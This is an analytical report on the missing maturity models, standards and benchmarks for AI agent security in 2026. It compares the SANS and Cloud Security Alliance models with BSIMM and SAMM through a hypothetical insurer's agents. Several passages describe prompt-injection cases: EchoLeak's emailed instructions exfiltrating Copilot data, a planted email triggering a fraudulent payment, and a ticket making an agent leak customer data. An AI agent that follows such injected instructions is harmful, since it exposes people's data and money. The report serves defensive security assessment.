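# The lack of accepted maturity models, standards and benchmarks for AI agent security in 2026

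## AI agents, and what maturity models, standards and benchmarks are for

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by calling tools and taking actions, with limited human direction. For example, a system that reads a customer's letter, looks up their file, decides what to do and sends the reply is an agent, while a chatbot that only drafts a letter is not. Companies that run agents want to know how well they secure them, and whether other companies do it better. For ordinary software, security managers have had shared ways of answering both questions since about 2009. For agents, they have a growing number of proposed methods, most of which appeared after August 2025, but no agreement on any of them.

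### Why an agent is harder to secure than ordinary software

A hypothetical insurance company has three agents. Its staff use an outside vendor's office assistant, which reads their email and documents and drafts replies. Its programmers use a coding agent that edits the company's software and runs commands. The company has also built its own claims agent, which reads email from policyholders and repair shops, checks each claim against the policy and can issue payments.

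*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a control loop around a language model, in which the system plans, calls tools, reads and writes memory, acts on its surroundings and decides when to stop. Most of the security problems come from that loop. An older claims program also takes input from strangers, but handles a claim form as data, and a programmer can specify which values each field accepts. A claims agent receives the company's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and the model has no reliable way to keep the two apart.

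The agent also logs in to the payment system through a non-human identity, an account or credential that belongs to software rather than a person. Whoever steers the agent can do whatever that account can do. Because the agent chooses its own actions, testers cannot list every path in advance, as they might for a fixed program. The same email may lead to a refusal in one run and a payment in the next, so passing a test once does not prove that the agent will pass again. Naik and colleagues add that a provider may change the underlying model without notice. Earlier test results may then no longer apply.

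Prompt injection exploits the first of these weaknesses. An attacker places instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant much like the insurer's. An outsider could email instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, it could pick up those instructions and send internal data to the outsider, without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Only Microsoft could make the fix, which shows how little control customers have over an agent they buy.

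Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026) lists a related vulnerability, CVE-2026-22708, that let agent instructions bypass the approval list in Cursor, a coding tool.

A company has to know which agents it has before it can protect them. An agent inventory is a record of every agent in use, with its owner, permissions and tools. Shadow AI is the tools and agents that people use at work without the organisation's knowledge or approval, so the inventory misses them. All 400 organisations in a survey by Cycode had AI-generated code in their software, and 19% claimed complete visibility into where and how they used AI. Cycode sells tools for finding AI use, so the figure deserves some caution, though the respondents had little reason to exaggerate their own weakness.

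### Five instruments and the questions they answer

A control is a safeguard that someone can check, such as a permission limit, an approval step or a log. People who discuss agent security often call any document that contains controls a "framework", which obscures that these documents serve quite different purposes.

| Instrument | Question | For the insurer's claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control catalogue: a list of safeguards | What could we do? | Options such as a cap on payments or a log of every tool call |
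| Standard: a document of requirements or guidance on which a recognised body has agreed | What ought we to do? | A requirement that a person approve payments above some sum |
| Certificate: an outside assessor's statement that the holder meets stated requirements | Has anyone else confirmed that we do it? | A document the insurer can show to a regulator or a business partner |
| Benchmark: a fixed set of tests that gives comparable scores | How does this agent do on the same tests as other agents? | The share of planted emails that trigger a wrong payment |
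| Maturity model: a scheme that places an organisation, process or product on ordered levels according to what it does | How far have we got, and what comes next? | A level, and the practices still missing for the next one |

The figure in the benchmark row is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make an agent do what the attacker wants. A low rate does not prove good security. Naik and colleagues point out that a benchmark score shows how one configuration performed on one set of tasks, but not whether the agent's makers documented its limits, required approval before consequential actions or kept a usable trace. The claims agent might resist every planted email in a test and still have no log from which to reconstruct a bad payment. A company with excellent paperwork can also run an agent that any competent fraudster could redirect.

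Maturity models differ in their unit of assessment, which may be a whole organisation, one type of deployment or one released agent. The choice matters for the insurer because its three agents carry very different risks. A single level for the company would average together an assistant the insurer cannot repair and a claims agent it wrote itself.

They also differ in what an assessor will accept as proof. An evidence grade measures how strongly a claim is supported, from a written policy at the bottom to an independent test at the top. In a self-assessment, the organisation scores itself and nobody outside checks.

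Any scheme's scores need to be reliable and valid. Scores are reliable if repeated assessments of the same thing give the same result, so two assessors who visit the insurer in the same week should assign it the same level. Scores are valid if they reflect what the scheme's makers intend them to reflect, which here is the security of agents. A scheme can be reliable without being valid. For example, every assessor might award the insurer level 3 for having a written policy on agents, even though the policy's existence doesn't show whether the claims agent pays fraudsters.

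### From CMM to BSIMM and SAMM

Maturity models came out of a purchasing problem. The US government wanted a method for judging the firms that wrote its software, and in November 1986 the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began work on one. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, trace the idea to a five-stage grid for quality management in Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality Is Free*. Engineers at IBM adapted the grid to software under Watts Humphrey, who took it with him to the SEI and added the notion of maturity levels. The SEI released the first full Capability Maturity Model (CMM) in 1991. Its five levels still shape most of the models that came later:

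1. Initial: work is ad hoc, and success depends on individuals.
2. Repeatable: managers track cost, schedule and functionality, and can repeat earlier successes on similar projects.
3. Defined: the organisation has a documented standard process, and every project uses an approved version of it.
4. Managed: the organisation measures its process and the quality of its products in detail, and controls both by the numbers.
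5. Optimizing: it uses those measurements, and trials of new ideas, to keep improving.

The levels form an ordinal scale. Level 4 is higher than level 2 but not twice as high, so averages of levels need care. Paulk and colleagues estimated that moving from level 1 to level 2 took several years, and each later step about two. They also separated capability, the range of results one can expect from a process, from performance, the results a project actually gets. Level 1 firms, they noted, often produced software that worked, though it was late and over budget. They claimed only that a higher level would narrow the range of likely results.

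An early misunderstanding is relevant to the models of 2026. In 1987, four years before the full model, the SEI published a short questionnaire as a simple aid for finding weak spots. Paulk and colleagues complained that too many users mistook the questionnaire for the model.

The CMM grew into Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which covers services and acquisition as well as software. Many US government contracts require CMMI. ISACA, a professional association for auditing and IT governance, took over the CMMI Institute in 2016. ISACA's *CMMI Updates Take Performance Improvements to the Next Level* credits CMMI with standardizing the meaning of "maturity level" across many industries, which is a fair claim even though ISACA owns the model. According to the same article, CMMI's emphasis shifted in 2018 from compliance with a process to measurable results.

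Two maturity models for software security, the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) and the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), share an origin in 2008 and 2009, according to OWASP SAMM's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) compared to Software Assurance Maturity Model*. BSIMM describes what firms do, while SAMM prescribes what they should do. Their levels also differ in meaning, since a level 3 activity in BSIMM is one that assessors rarely see, whereas level 3 in SAMM means mastery of a practice at scale.

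BSIMM remains the clearest working example of peer comparison, in which an organisation compares itself with others like it. It began with nine firms, according to *What is the BSIMM?* by Black Duck, the security company that now runs the model. Assessors interview the people in charge of a firm's software security and mark on a scorecard which activities from a fixed list the firm carries out. They keep each scorecard confidential and publish only the totals, which any firm can then compare with its own scorecard.

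McGraw, Migues and West illustrate this in *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9*, the 2018 edition, with an imaginary company called FakeFirm. The edition covers 120 real firms and lists 116 activities, of which FakeFirm performs 37. FakeFirm creates attack patterns specific to particular technologies, which only 10 of the 120 firms do, but it has not identified its obligations over personal data, which 101 of them have done. That gap is reason enough to ask why, even without a maturity level. The 120 firms also included ten insurers, enough to chart insurance as a group without exposing any one company, so an insurer could compare its software security with that of its industry.

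The totals show only which activities are common. McGraw and colleagues identify the most common activity in each of the model's twelve practices, but decline to conclude that every firm needs even those twelve. The firms in the pool had also agreed to be assessed, and many were large banks and technology companies, so they are probably better at security than the average firm.

Black Duck (2026) reports that the current edition, BSIMM16, draws on 111 organisations and contains 128 activities. It covers AI heavily, mostly as a way to write code and as a tool for attackers. For example, 12% more organisations now rank risks to decide where they can safely use AI-written code. For the first time, a new edition left the framework's structure unchanged, and Black Duck takes this as a sign that the field has settled. The field seems less settled for agents. Naik and colleagues reviewed the established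 software maturity models and found none that addresses failures specific to agents, such as looping endlessly, acting on injected instructions, or taking consequential steps that nobody approved.

SAMM belongs to OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. SAMM groups 15 security practices under five business functions and defines three maturity levels for each practice, plus an implicit level zero. Any organisation can assess itself at no cost and choose its own target levels. Comparison with peers has been harder, because OWASP SAMM's *Benchmark Report* draws on only 30 assessments, mostly of large multinationals. Their average score is 1.44 out of 3, which the report's publishers consider too high to be typical. A bank would want to compare itself with similar banks in its region, but a dataset of 30 assessments is too small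 to allow that without revealing which banks they are.

The report also shows that outside assessors gave higher scores than organisations gave themselves, although SAMM veterans had expected organisations to overrate themselves. Over 80% of the 30 assessments came from outside assessors, so at most five were self-assessments, too few to draw a conclusion from. The publishers suspect that teams prepare more for an outside assessor, or bring one in only after fixing the problems their own assessment found.

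### What exists for agents in late 2026, and what does not

Some of the attempts below cover AI security or AI adoption in general, including agents, while others cover only agents. Cycode gives the release months of the five organisational models.

- 2024: AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against injected instructions.
- 2025: AIUC-1, a standard and certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.
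- 2025: the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, a prototype from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons that grades an agent product task by task.
- August 2025: the OWASP AI Maturity Assessment, which adapts SAMM to AI systems.
- February 2026: the AI Agent Standards Initiative of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- May 2026: the AI Security Maturity Model of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, with three pillars and five stages.
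- May 2026: the AI Security Maturity Model of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, with twelve categories and five levels.
- June 2026: OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, a grid of nine adoption tiers and five governance levels.
- June 2026: the AI Adoption Maturity Model from the consultancy Accenture and the SEI, with eight dimensions, one of them risk and governance.
- 2026: the Agent Maturity Compass, an open-source tool that grades individual agents on levels 0 to 5.
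- October 2026: AgentStripes, which places one released version of an agent on one of eight levels.

The insurer could now work out its own level on schemes such as the SANS and Cloud Security Alliance models, but it could not compare its results with other insurers', because nobody publishes pooled results for agent security as BSIMM's assessors do for software security. None of these schemes is accepted widely enough for a customer or regulator to ask for a specific level on it and expect the insurer to have one.

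There is also no published study showing that organisations or agents at higher levels have fewer or smaller security incidents. When Naik and colleagues searched the literature in October 2026, they found only two products that score agents in a way that gives weight to evidence, the SANS model and the Agent Maturity Compass. Both come from industry and neither has peer-reviewed validation, which Naik and colleagues say is also true of the levels in their own AgentStripes. Many benchmarks exist, but few cover what matters most for the claims agent, which has authority to pay money to people who write to it. Of the 103 benchmarks in their collection, a keyword search flagged 8 for authorisation, 11 for consequential actions and 3 for the security of an agent's memory.

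## The SANS AI Security Maturity Model

In the year before May 2026, security managers repeatedly told the SANS Institute that they had read the standards on AI and understood the risks, but still did not know what to do in practice (SANS Institute, 2026). In response, Chris Cochran, its vice president of AI security, wrote a maturity model, which SANS published on 11 May. The model grades a whole organisation and covers all its AI, including agents.

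### Three pillars and five stages

Cochran's *SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* (2026) divides the work into three pillars, which come from the SANS Institute's earlier guide to AI adoption, *Own AI Securely* (2025).

- Protect: securing the organisation's own AI against attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- Utilize: using AI to detect threats, automate responses and strengthen the security team's work.
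- Govern: the policy and oversight behind the other two.

The five stages resemble those of the CMM, down to the words "Defined", "Managed" and "Optimizing" in the last three names. Orlando (2026), in *Crossing the AI security chasm with the SANS AI security maturity model*, describes them roughly as follows:

1. Unaware / Ad Hoc: employees use AI as they like, and nobody keeps an inventory.
2. Reactive / Policy-Emerging: a policy exists, but it says little more than "don't use AI" or "use with caution".
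3. Defined / Risk-Informed: employees have approved AI tools, and security assessments include AI systems.
4. Managed / Integrated: the organisation measures results and puts numbers on its risks.
5. Optimizing / Adaptive: defences improve themselves. Elements of this stage exist mainly in large technology companies, defence contractors and firms built around AI.

Orlando, who works for the browser security vendor Push Security, places most of the security leaders he talks to between stages 1 and 2. Reaching stage 3 is hard partly because of what SANS calls the "Framework of No", in which a company blocks AI tools, employees keep using them through personal accounts, and the security team can no longer see what they do. To get out of this, the company needs automated discovery of the AI in use, controls designed for AI and a governance body that spans departments.

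Cochran doesn't expect everyone to reach stage 5. He recommends stage 2 for an organisation that uses only basic AI features in bought software, and stage 3 or above for most organisations that process regulated data or put AI in front of customers. The insurer does both, so it should aim for at least stage 3.

### Scoring the insurer

An organisation answers each question with a score from 0 to 5, but can score no more than 2 without documents to support the answer. Each pillar also gets a score from 0 to 5, and the total is a weighted average of the three. The default weights are 35% for Protect, 30% for Utilize and 35% for Govern.

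The Governance Floor Rule then caps the overall stage at one above the Govern stage, and the Minimum Pillar Rule caps it at one above the lowest pillar.

Suppose the insurer can document scores of 5 for Protect and Utilize, but claims a 4 for Govern without documents for any of its governance answers.

| | Weight | As claimed | After the evidence cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 35% | 5, adding 1.75 | 5, adding 1.75 |
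| Utilize | 30% | 5, adding 1.50 | 5, adding 1.50 |
| Govern | 35% | 4, adding 1.40 | 2, adding 0.70 |
| Weighted score | | 4.65 | 3.95 |
| Highest stage the two rules allow | | 5 | 3 |
| Overall stage | | 4 or 5 | 3 |

The stage is given as "4 or 5" because the results page of the online assessment, SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), shows a weighted score and then a "raw stage" before caps, but no rule for converting the score into the stage. A score of 4.65 means stage 5 if SANS rounds to the nearest whole number and stage 4 if it rounds down. The last column shows 3 because the rules lower the insurer to that stage either way.

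Stage 3 is still a generous result. On the online scale, a 3 for Govern requires a chartered governance committee and an entry for AI on the company's risk register. The insurer can document neither, yet it reaches Stage 3, its target.

The Governance Floor Rule is also redundant, because any total that satisfies the Minimum Pillar Rule already satisfies it. Govern is one of the three pillars, so its score cannot be lower than the lowest pillar score. Cochran may state the rule separately for emphasis.

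More oddly, the Minimum Pillar Rule can place a company that secures its agents very well at a low stage. Suppose the insurer scores 5 on both Protect and Govern, but scores 1 on Utilize because its security team doesn't use AI. Its weighted score is 3.8, but the rule lowers it to stage 2, the same stage as companies whose only AI policy is a ban.

This happens because Utilize measures how a security team uses AI, not how secure its organisation's agents are. In the SecureTalk podcast interview *An AI Security Maturity Model for CISOs, with Chris Cochran (SANS)* (2026), Cochran explained why the model includes it. He holds regular dinners for security leaders, where about half the guests call themselves AI sceptics, and he tells them they can't remain sceptics because attackers already use AI. That may well be good advice for a security team, but a customer can't learn whether the claims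 agent is safe from how the insurer triages its alerts.

### What Cochran asks about agents

From stage 3, every agent must have a documented human owner, and the organisation must manage its non-human identities. At the insurer, the claims agent would log in to the payment system under its own account, with access only to what it needs, and a named person would be responsible for the agent.

Cochran also proposes a "Principle of Least Agency". Security teams have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its work requires. Under least agency, the organisation first confirms that an agent needs to act on its own at all, and then decides what it may access. The insurer would have to ask whether the claims agent must issue payments or could prepare them for a clerk to release. If a clerk releases them, a planted email can produce a bad draft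 but not a payment. Under least privilege alone, the agent's account might be tightly limited but still able to pay a fraudster.

Cochran also separates two kinds of incident. If an email with injected instructions makes the claims agent pay a fraudster, the security team is responsible. If the agent invents a policy clause and underpays an honest customer, the legal or risk department is responsible. The distinction is useful because both incidents would first appear as a wrong payment, and each department might otherwise wait for the other to act.

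The requirements become more technical at the higher stages. Orlando reports that stage 3 includes checking AI tools and plugins while they run, and that stage 4 includes monitoring agents' behaviour in real time and defending against attacks that exploit trust between AI systems. For example, an attacker might use the insurer's office assistant to pass instructions to its claims agent.

### The 15-question version

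The online assessment has five questions for each pillar and takes about ten minutes. Six of the 15 questions mention agents, and the difference between a 2 and a 3 on these shows what SANS considers adequate.

| Question | Earns a 2 | Earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems, models and agents | Approved tools only, with known gaps | Full coverage, with owners, data classes and approved uses |
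| Origin and integrity of bought models, plugins and agents | Occasional manual checks | A set process and documented vendor assessments |
| Agents' identity and access | Some agents have their own credentials | Every agent has its own identity, limited access and a documented human owner |
| Security in development | Security staff advise case by case | Security is part of the whole development process |
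| Acceptable use policy | An all-or-nothing policy that people work around | A policy that treats agents separately from chatbots |
| Incidents and audit trail | The general incident process | AI-specific procedures, and logs that follow each agent step and tool call |

These are sensible questions, especially the one about whether audit trails let the organisation trace a harmful action back to the person who authorised it. The insurer would need that information after a bad payment.

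The short online version leaves out the full model's indicators, metrics and sequence of steps for each stage, along with the requirements an organisation must meet before it advances. It also doesn't mention least agency, and the only limits it lists on the total are the two cap rules. Suppose the claims agent logs in to the payment system with an employee's password. The insurer scores 1 on the identity question and 5 on the other four Protect questions. If the pillar score is a plain average, which SANS doesn't specify, Protect comes to 4.2. With Utilize at 5 and Govern at 4, the total is 4.37, and neither rule lowers it. The online version would put the insurer at stage 4, but under the full model the insurer could not pass stage 2 until it stopped the agent from using the employee's password.

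In the late 1980s, users of the CMM mistook its short questionnaire for the model, and users of the SANS model could easily make the same mistake. Many people will spend ten minutes on the online version and never read the eBook, although the results page points them to it. SANS sells training, and the page also offers a call with one of its advisers, who can "map a training path".

### How much a stage tells an outsider

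The cap on undocumented claims is the model's best feature. SANS Institute argues that a 30-person company with evidence for stage 2 is more secure than a large enterprise that claims stage 3 without documents. This isn't always true, because a company can have working controls it never wrote down, but a customer has good reason to trust the smaller company's claim more.

The organisation still judges its own evidence. In the online version, the cap is only an instruction for respondents to give themselves at most 2 if they cannot point to "a document, policy, or metric", so a policy alone counts as evidence. AgentStripes and the MLCommons ladder distinguish more grades of evidence, though for a single agent. The cap also works better for some pillars than others. Much of governance consists of documents, so an insurer that lacks a committee charter can write one in a week. A document about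 the claims agent's permissions is much weaker proof, because the actual permissions may differ.

The answers may also depend on who fills in the form. Optro's *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* reports that half of leaders but only a third of practitioners in SANS's 2026 survey on AI said a formal AI governance programme existed.

Assessors could even disagree about what the pillars cover. Cochran defines Protect as securing the organisation's own AI. Orlando describes it as defence against attacks that use AI, such as phishing pages that steal employees' logins. An assessor who followed Orlando could give the insurer a high Protect score for stopping phishing, while one who followed Cochran would assess the security of its claims agent. Their scores might differ widely, which is a reliability problem.

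The online score also has a validity problem, because it doesn't include the attack success rate. One Protect question covers how rigorously the organisation tests its AI against prompt injection and other attacks. The top score of 5 goes to continuous testing that finds new attack techniques on its own, whatever the results. The insurer could therefore score 5 for testing its claims agent every night, even if the agent paid the fraudster every time.

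Some practices that raise an organisation's Utilize score also make its agents harder to secure. A 5 on automated response requires AI agents with authority to carry out basic fixes on the organisation's systems. An organisation that follows Cochran's advice to apply the principle of least agency might decide that its security agents should only recommend fixes, and it would then not qualify for a 5.

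The model's default weights vary by industry. Govern counts for 40% in the government and defence profile and 45% in the education and research profile. With these defaults, an insurer and a university that both score 3.8 on Protect, 3.8 on Utilize and 3.0 on Govern would have overall scores of 3.52 and 3.44 respectively. If SANS rounds to the nearest stage, the insurer would be at stage 4 and the university at stage 3, despite identical answers. Different weights may suit organisations with different risks, but they prevent the stage from serving as a common measure across industries. In his interview with SecureTalk, Cochran also invited users to change the weights and discard whatever doesn't apply to them. That makes the model more useful inside one company, but an outsider would need to know what the company changed.

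### Field validation and data

Cochran writes that field assessments with practitioners validated the model, and that a panel reviewed it. The panel included contributors from Microsoft, the Cloud Security Alliance, OWASP's AI Exchange project and the companies Zenity and Aizome. SANS does not say how many field assessments were done or what they found. It also has not published a test of whether two assessors would place the same organization at the same stage. The assessments may have shown that practitioners found the questions clear and useful, but that would not be evidence that a higher stage means better security.

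Two months after publication, Cochran was still calling the model a living document and collecting feedback from customers who had tried it. Most used it to assess themselves, and he coached some of them. He said consulting firms were considering using it with their own clients, but there was no scheme for outside assessment. WaterISAC's *New SANS Framework Helps Organizations Assess AI Security Readiness* recommends the model to water utilities as a possible starting point.

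*SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ (Gulf Region Edition) eBook* (Cochran) tells organisations they can "benchmark where you stand", but there are no pooled results yet for them to compare themselves with. SANS plans to present findings on 11 February 2027 from the 2026 SANS AI Security Maturity Benchmark, a survey built on the model. *2027 SANS AI Security Maturity Benchmark Survey Insights Event* promises comparisons by industry, size, region and level of AI adoption. The insurer might then be able to compare itself with its peers, as it already can for ordinary software through BSIMM. BSIMM relies on outside assessors, but SANS has not said whether anyone will check the survey answers. The event will also address whether organisations are as mature as they believe, which their own answers alone cannot establish.

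## The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Security Maturity Model

The Cloud Security Alliance released its *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) on 19 May 2026, eight days after SANS published a model with almost the same name. Like the SANS model, the AISMM grades a whole organisation, but it does not assess how well the security team uses AI in its own work, which the Alliance considers a subject for a different model. An insurer whose security team avoids AI would therefore lose little on the AISMM, but the SANS rules could hold it at stage 2.

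The model assesses a company's security programme, meaning the policies, people, tools and routines that protect all its AI. The Alliance states that the model does not show whether a particular AI project is secure. The model assumes that the company already has an ordinary security programme, and covers only what AI adds or changes.

Mogull (2026) explains in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* that the model's structure comes from the Alliance's older Cloud Security Maturity Model. Rich Mogull, the Alliance's chief analyst, also wrote the cloud model, which the Alliance says hundreds of organisations have used.

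### Twelve categories and three deployment types

The twelve categories fall into three domains. The foundational domain covers what everything else depends on, the structural domain covers the AI systems, and the procedural domain covers the processes that keep those systems secure over time. All twelve categories apply to the insurer's claims agent.

| Domain | Category | What it would cover for the claims agent |
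|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Governance | Who approved the agent, and its entry in the register of approved uses |
| Foundational | Organisation management | Technical barriers that enforce the policy and contain the damage from a hijacked agent |
| Foundational | Identity and access management (IAM) | The agent's own account in the payment system, and the limits on it |
| Foundational | Security monitoring | Logs of what the agent does, and alerts based on them |
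| Structural | Infrastructure security and resilience | The servers and networks it runs on |
| Structural | Model security | The choice of model, and a fixed version of it |
| Structural | Application security | Its standing instructions, filters on what it reads and writes, and human approval of payments |
| Structural | Data security | Which customer files it can retrieve |
| Procedural | Risk and provider assessment | Checks on the company that supplies the model |
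| Procedural | AI-supported development and supply chain | The software components in it, and the coding agent that helped to write it |
| Procedural | Privacy, compliance and audit | A privacy assessment, and records for auditors |
| Procedural | Incident response | A plan for the day a planted email triggers a payment |

An organisation rates itself in each category at one of five levels: Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable or Efficient. They range from no coordinated AI security to a fully automated, continuously improving programme. The Alliance calls the levels qualitative descriptions of common practice, so applying arithmetic to them, as SANS does to its pillars, would make little sense.

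The Alliance also distinguishes three types of deployment. A self-hosted model runs on the company's own infrastructure. With platform as a service (PaaS), the company reaches a model through a cloud provider's managed service, such as Amazon's Bedrock. With API/SaaS, it calls the model provider directly or uses an AI feature in software it has bought, as the insurer does with its office assistant. Each objective in the maturity model is labeled with the types it applies to, so a company that only buys AI features can skip the other objectives.

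These labels describe where the model runs, not what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose the insurer runs two systems on Bedrock, a chatbot that explains policy terms and the claims agent. Both are PaaS, so the filter selects the same objectives for both, although only the claims agent can send money to a fraudster.

### Inside a control objective

Each category has one to three control objectives at each level from 2 to 5, for a total of between 48 and 144. Each objective briefly states an outcome that an organisation can check. Its identifier includes its level, so MOD-03.1 is the first Level 3 objective in Model Security. A spreadsheet lists the objectives, and a companion document gives the reasoning and evidence for each.

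The objective below is invented, but it follows the Alliance's format. The mapping row refers to the AI Controls Matrix, the Alliance's catalogue of AI safeguards. The two controls in that row are real and appear in Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control ID | IAM-03.x |
| Maturity level | 3 |
| Name | Separate identities for agents |
| Control objective | Every agent in use has its own account, a named owner and only the permissions its task requires |
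| Deployment types | All |
| Manual or automated check | Either |
| Mapping to the AI Controls Matrix | IAM-05 Least Privilege; IAM-13 Uniquely Identifiable Users |
| External references | OWASP's list of risks for agents |
| Rationale | A company can do this only if it knows which agents it has and who answers for each |
| Description | Covers bought agents as well as those the company built |
| Evidence | The payment system's list of accounts, matched against the agent inventory |

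The identifiers are easy to confuse. In the matrix, IAM-03 is the Identity Inventory control, and the number does not indicate maturity.

The Alliance chose objectives that distinguish one level from the next, and did not try to list everything a company should do. For example, a company that has given each agent a separate account and an owner has probably also searched for its agents and decided who is responsible for them, so the first two steps are evidence of the others. Meeting an objective means only that the company is likely to be at or near the objective's level.

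Some objectives describe practices that no company should settle for. The Alliance's example for Level 2 is "manual reconciliation across three sources". The insurer might compare purchase records, network logs and cloud bills by hand to find out which AI tools its staff use. This is slow and error-prone, and would look odd in a list of recommended safeguards, but it distinguishes the insurer from a company that has never looked and from one whose tools find new agents automatically.

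Level 1 has no objectives because it is the starting point. A company at this level has no capabilities specific to AI security, so there is nothing to measure.

Such indicators become less informative to an assessor once a company works towards them directly. The Alliance encourages companies to do this by finding the objectives they miss, ranking the gaps by risk and assigning people to close them. The insurer could meet the invented objective in an afternoon by creating three accounts, trimming their permissions and entering the head of IT as the owner of all three agents. An assessor would find real accounts with a real person named as owner, but the insurer would still have no way of noticing a fourth agent.

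### The AI Controls Matrix and AI-CAIQ

For a full list of safeguards, the Alliance refers readers to the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports 247 controls in 18 domains. The matrix extends an older one for cloud security, so much of it concerns ordinary matters such as buildings, staff and laptops. In Bregkou's comparison with AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, 97 of the 247 controls cover general company security that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards. Only 13 are in the model security domain, though others, such as a control against prompt injection, also deal with AI.

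The controls that apply to a company depend on its role. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists five roles: model provider, cloud service provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider and AI customer. The insurer is an AI customer for its office assistant. It is probably also an application provider for the claims agent, which it built itself.

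The controls in the matrix have no levels. For example, A&A-02 requires independent audits at least once a year. For companies that only use AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) scale this requirement down to getting the provider's audit report, checking it for relevant gaps and raising any concerns. This advice is realistic for the office assistant because only the vendor can fix its flaws.

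The AI Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) turns the matrix into 320 questions. A company can answer them about its own systems or send them to a vendor, and it can submit its answers to the Alliance's assurance scheme for AI. The insurer could ask the office assistant's vendor to complete the questionnaire before renewing the contract.

The mapping field connects the matrix to the maturity model. If the insurer wants to reach Level 4 in Model Security, it can look up that level's objectives and follow the mapping to the detailed controls in the matrix. Some objectives have no counterpart in the matrix, including the hand-made comparison at Level 2. The Alliance released version 1.1 of the matrix in June, a month after the AISMM, so anyone using the mapping should check which version it refers to.

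### A good programme with a bad agent

*Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026), a guest article on the Alliance's website, describes an agent much like the insurer's that answers support tickets. One ticket contains a planted instruction to look up another customer's details and include them in the reply, and the agent does so. Nobody stole a credential, and the agent stayed within its account's permissions. Someone had set up its access for a two-week pilot by copying an existing role that could read the entire customer table, and nobody narrowed it afterwards. Borah works for Akto, which sells security for agents, but forgotten pilots are common enough to make the example plausible.

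A company could have such an agent and still reach a good maturity level for IAM. Suppose the insurer grows to 40 agents and counts the invented objective as met when 95% of them comply. It would then meet the objective with 38 agents whose accounts are well limited, and the claims agent could be one of the other two.

Borah also warns against averaging identity management results for agents and employees, because a strong result for employees can hide a very poor one for agents. The AISMM's IAM category covers both, so its level may mostly reflect how employees log in. Assessing how well agents' identities are managed therefore requires reading the results for the individual objectives.

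Borah's preferred measure is the time between an attacker compromising a credential and that credential becoming useless. Borah argues that this time can't be short unless the company knows its agents and their owners, has limited the agents' access and can revoke it. Most of that is plausible, but a company can revoke access quickly without having limited it. The insurer could cancel the claims agent's credential within ten seconds and still have given it every customer's file. A fraudulent payment may also go through in that time.

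The Alliance recommends using the AICM and AI-CAIQ for individual deployments. This would help, because anyone who answered honestly about least privilege for the claims agent should discover its excessive access. But AI-CAIQ records which controls a company says it has, so the insurer could answer all 320 questions without testing the agent with a planted email.

A low overall level can also understate how safe a particular agent is. The Alliance expects a team that already runs agents in production to be ahead of an older department that has just switched on Copilot. If the claims agent's developers are unusually careful, their agent may be much safer than the insurer's overall level suggests.

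### Public review and the freedom to substitute

During the model's final review, Martin (2026) reported in *From Cloud to AI* that 60 reviewers from around the world had sent in more than 600 comments. The comments led to changes, including the labels for deployment types and new boundaries between several categories. But Mogull says they concerned the model's structure. The Alliance published the control objectives before they had been through public review because it wanted to get the model into use quickly. Mogull invited users to report which objectives were too strict, too lax, unclear or missing. By early December 2026, the Alliance had announced neither the results of that review nor a version after 1.0.

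This is a serious gap because companies measure themselves against the objectives. Sixty reviewers can agree that security monitoring deserves a category and still disagree about what separates Level 3 from Level 4. According to Securosis' *Check Out the Shiny New Cloud Security Maturity Model 2.0*, the Alliance did hold a public review of version 2.0 of the cloud model, which has nearly 100 control objectives and controls.

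The cloud model also had a free dashboard that rated a company's cloud accounts automatically. Mogull wants as much of the AISMM as possible to be automated too. This may be its best feature, because two assessors who run the same query on the same accounts should get the same answer, while two people reading the same policy might not. Most objectives on governance and process still need a person to check them.

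Many users will begin with the rough self-assessment that the Cloud Security Alliance suggests, in which a company spends about 30 minutes comparing itself with the general descriptions of the levels. Cycode cites survey data in which 90% of organisations claimed to have visibility into their AI, while 59% confirmed or suspected shadow AI. A 30-minute self-assessment is unlikely to correct mistaken claims of visibility. For any serious claim, Cycode recommends naming a person who can produce the evidence within one business day.

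A company may also replace the Alliance's objectives with its own if they represent the same level of maturity. This is sensible for a company that wants to improve, because a 200-person software firm and a global bank work differently, but each company decides for itself what counts as equivalent. One insurer might keep the invented objective on separate accounts, while another replaces it with a quarterly review of agents' permissions. Both could report Level 3 for IAM, although a quarterly review could leave an agent with excessive access for three months.

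The Alliance offers paying members a guided assessment, monthly work with its analysts and an annual progress report. The Alliance's *CSA Enterprise Membership* calls part of this "strategic benchmarking", but describes it as insight into the member's own maturity and progress. The insurer could learn whether it had improved since last year, but not how other insurers were doing, which it can learn from BSIMM.

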